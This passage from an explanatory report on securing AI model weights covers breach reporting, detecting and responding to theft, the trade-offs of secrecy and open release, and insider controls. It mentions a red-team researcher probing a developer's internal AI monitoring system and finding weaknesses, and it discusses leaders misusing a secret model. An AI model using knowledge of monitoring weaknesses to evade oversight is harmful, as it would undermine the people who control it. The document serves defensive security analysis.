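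The code requires a developer to report a serious security breach, including the theft of weights, to the EU's AI Office within five days, even if no one has been hurt. This limits damage much better than a rule that applies only after someone is hurt. But a developer can report only the breaches it discovers, and the code does not explicitly require protection against states. A company that expects a state to attack it is supposed to plan for that too, so the company largely decides whether to defend against states.

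### After a theft

RAND's 2024 report does not cover what to do after a theft. The first task is to detect the theft, and state hackers often remain inside a network for years before anyone finds them. A developer can watch for unusual outgoing traffic and plant decoys, such as a false weights file that no employee has reason to open. It also needs detailed records, stored where an intruder cannot alter them, to establish which model the thieves took, how complete their copy is and whether they also took code.

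If a thief took an encrypted file without its key, the developer can still make the theft harmless. It can encrypt its own copy with a new key and destroy the old key, as long as nobody has copied the old one. A quick response can also stop a theft in progress, especially if a limit on outgoing data has made it take weeks.

Stolen logins and access keys are easier to deal with. In the Mythos Preview case, Anthropic cut off the intruders within 90 minutes of learning about them, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. The intruders had already been using the model for about two weeks, so noticing them sooner would have helped far more than responding faster. After any break-in, a company should also replace other passwords and keys the intruders might have seen, because intruders often keep a second way in.

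Once a thief has usable weights, the developer cannot revoke them, so it has to limit what the thief can do with them. Cloud companies can look for customers who upload a model of the same size and structure. Governments can investigate large purchases of AI chips. Other AI companies need to be warned, because the same intruder may target them next.

The developer can probably help the public most by giving defenders the same abilities before the thief can use them. If a competent team needs about a month to set up a stolen model, the developer could spend that month letting software makers, hospitals and power companies use the model to find and fix their own flaws. Anthropic has already done something similar by giving selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview. Before the WannaCry attack, hospitals had 59 days to install a free update and many did not, which suggests that a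 month would be too short for many defenders.

A developer may keep quiet about a theft to protect its reputation or to avoid alerting the thief. OpenAI told neither the public nor the FBI about its 2023 break-in. A few days of secrecy can help investigators follow an intruder, but a longer silence leaves possible victims unprepared. A sensible compromise is to tell the government and the most exposed organisations immediately, and the public when the investigation no longer depends on secrecy.

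### The costs of secrecy, and the case for openness

Strong security slows research. Rosen told the Financial Times that better protection would mean isolating systems, controlling suppliers more strictly and restricting what employees can see, and that these measures could delay better models. If code had to be tested and signed first, researchers could no longer try out an idea on the best model in a few minutes.

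A rough calculation shows when the delay is worth accepting. Suppose security measures slow a company's research by 10 per cent for a year, which costs it 1.2 months of progress, and that a theft would wipe out a six-month lead. Judged by the lead alone, the measures pay for themselves if they reduce the chance of a theft that year by more than:

1.2 ÷ 6 = 20 percentage points

It is hard to say whether SL4 or SL5 would pass this test, because nobody knows how likely a theft is or how much such measures would reduce the risk. The calculation also leaves out harm to people outside the company. If someone uses a stolen model to shut down hospitals, most of the harm falls on the hospitals, so a company that considers only its own lead will spend too little on security. This supports Neuberger's view that governments should require more security.

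Companies can also avoid part of the slowdown by applying the strictest rules only to their few most dangerous models. Thiergart and colleagues would keep weaker models outside the enclaves, where researchers could use them more freely.

The loss of outside scrutiny is harder to avoid. If only a few dozen people can examine a powerful model, the company can more easily overlook or hide the model's faults. Publishing the weaknesses in Anthropic's controls would help attackers, but the company's redactions already prevent outsiders from judging those controls. Strict monitoring could also discourage employees from revealing that their company is behaving recklessly.

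Developers can meet part of this objection by giving a few trusted outsiders access. A researcher from METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring system and found several new weaknesses, some of which the company has fixed. Amodei and Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, want independent evaluators to have regular access to AI companies' internal systems. Spies could exploit this access, so the evaluators would need the same vetting as employees. They would also need to be free to publish unwelcome conclusions without the company's approval. SB 53 protects some employees who report serious dangers to the authorities, which gives them a lawful alternative to leaking documents.

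Security could also concentrate power. A company at SL5 might have a model far better than anyone else's that few people know about and even fewer can use. Its leaders could use the model for their own political or commercial ends, and because of the isolation that protects it from spies, few people would see them do it. Government involvement might replace this danger with another, since officials could use a secret model against the government's opponents.

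Rules that protect against insiders can also limit a company's leaders, if the company applies them to everyone. Anthropic's recommendation for the industry covers theft by the chief executive. A rule that two people must approve every use of the weights would stop one person from acting alone, but not a group of executives who agreed with each other. To stop such a group, someone outside the company has to know what the model can do and who is using it.

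Supporters of open release argue that if developers published their weights, no company or government could monopolise the technology, anyone could check a model for faults, and hospitals or small countries could run it without depending on an American company. Open models also follow closed ones within months, so expensive security may provide only a short delay.

That delay can matter a great deal in hacking, because defenders need time to repair flaws. Publication is also irreversible, while a developer that keeps its weights safe can still release them later, after testing what hostile retraining can do, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Many models are harmless enough to publish immediately, and RAND sees no point in guarding individual copies of those. Theft takes the choice away from the developer, and a thief who keeps the model for itself gives nothing to the researchers, hospitals and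 small countries that open release is meant to help.
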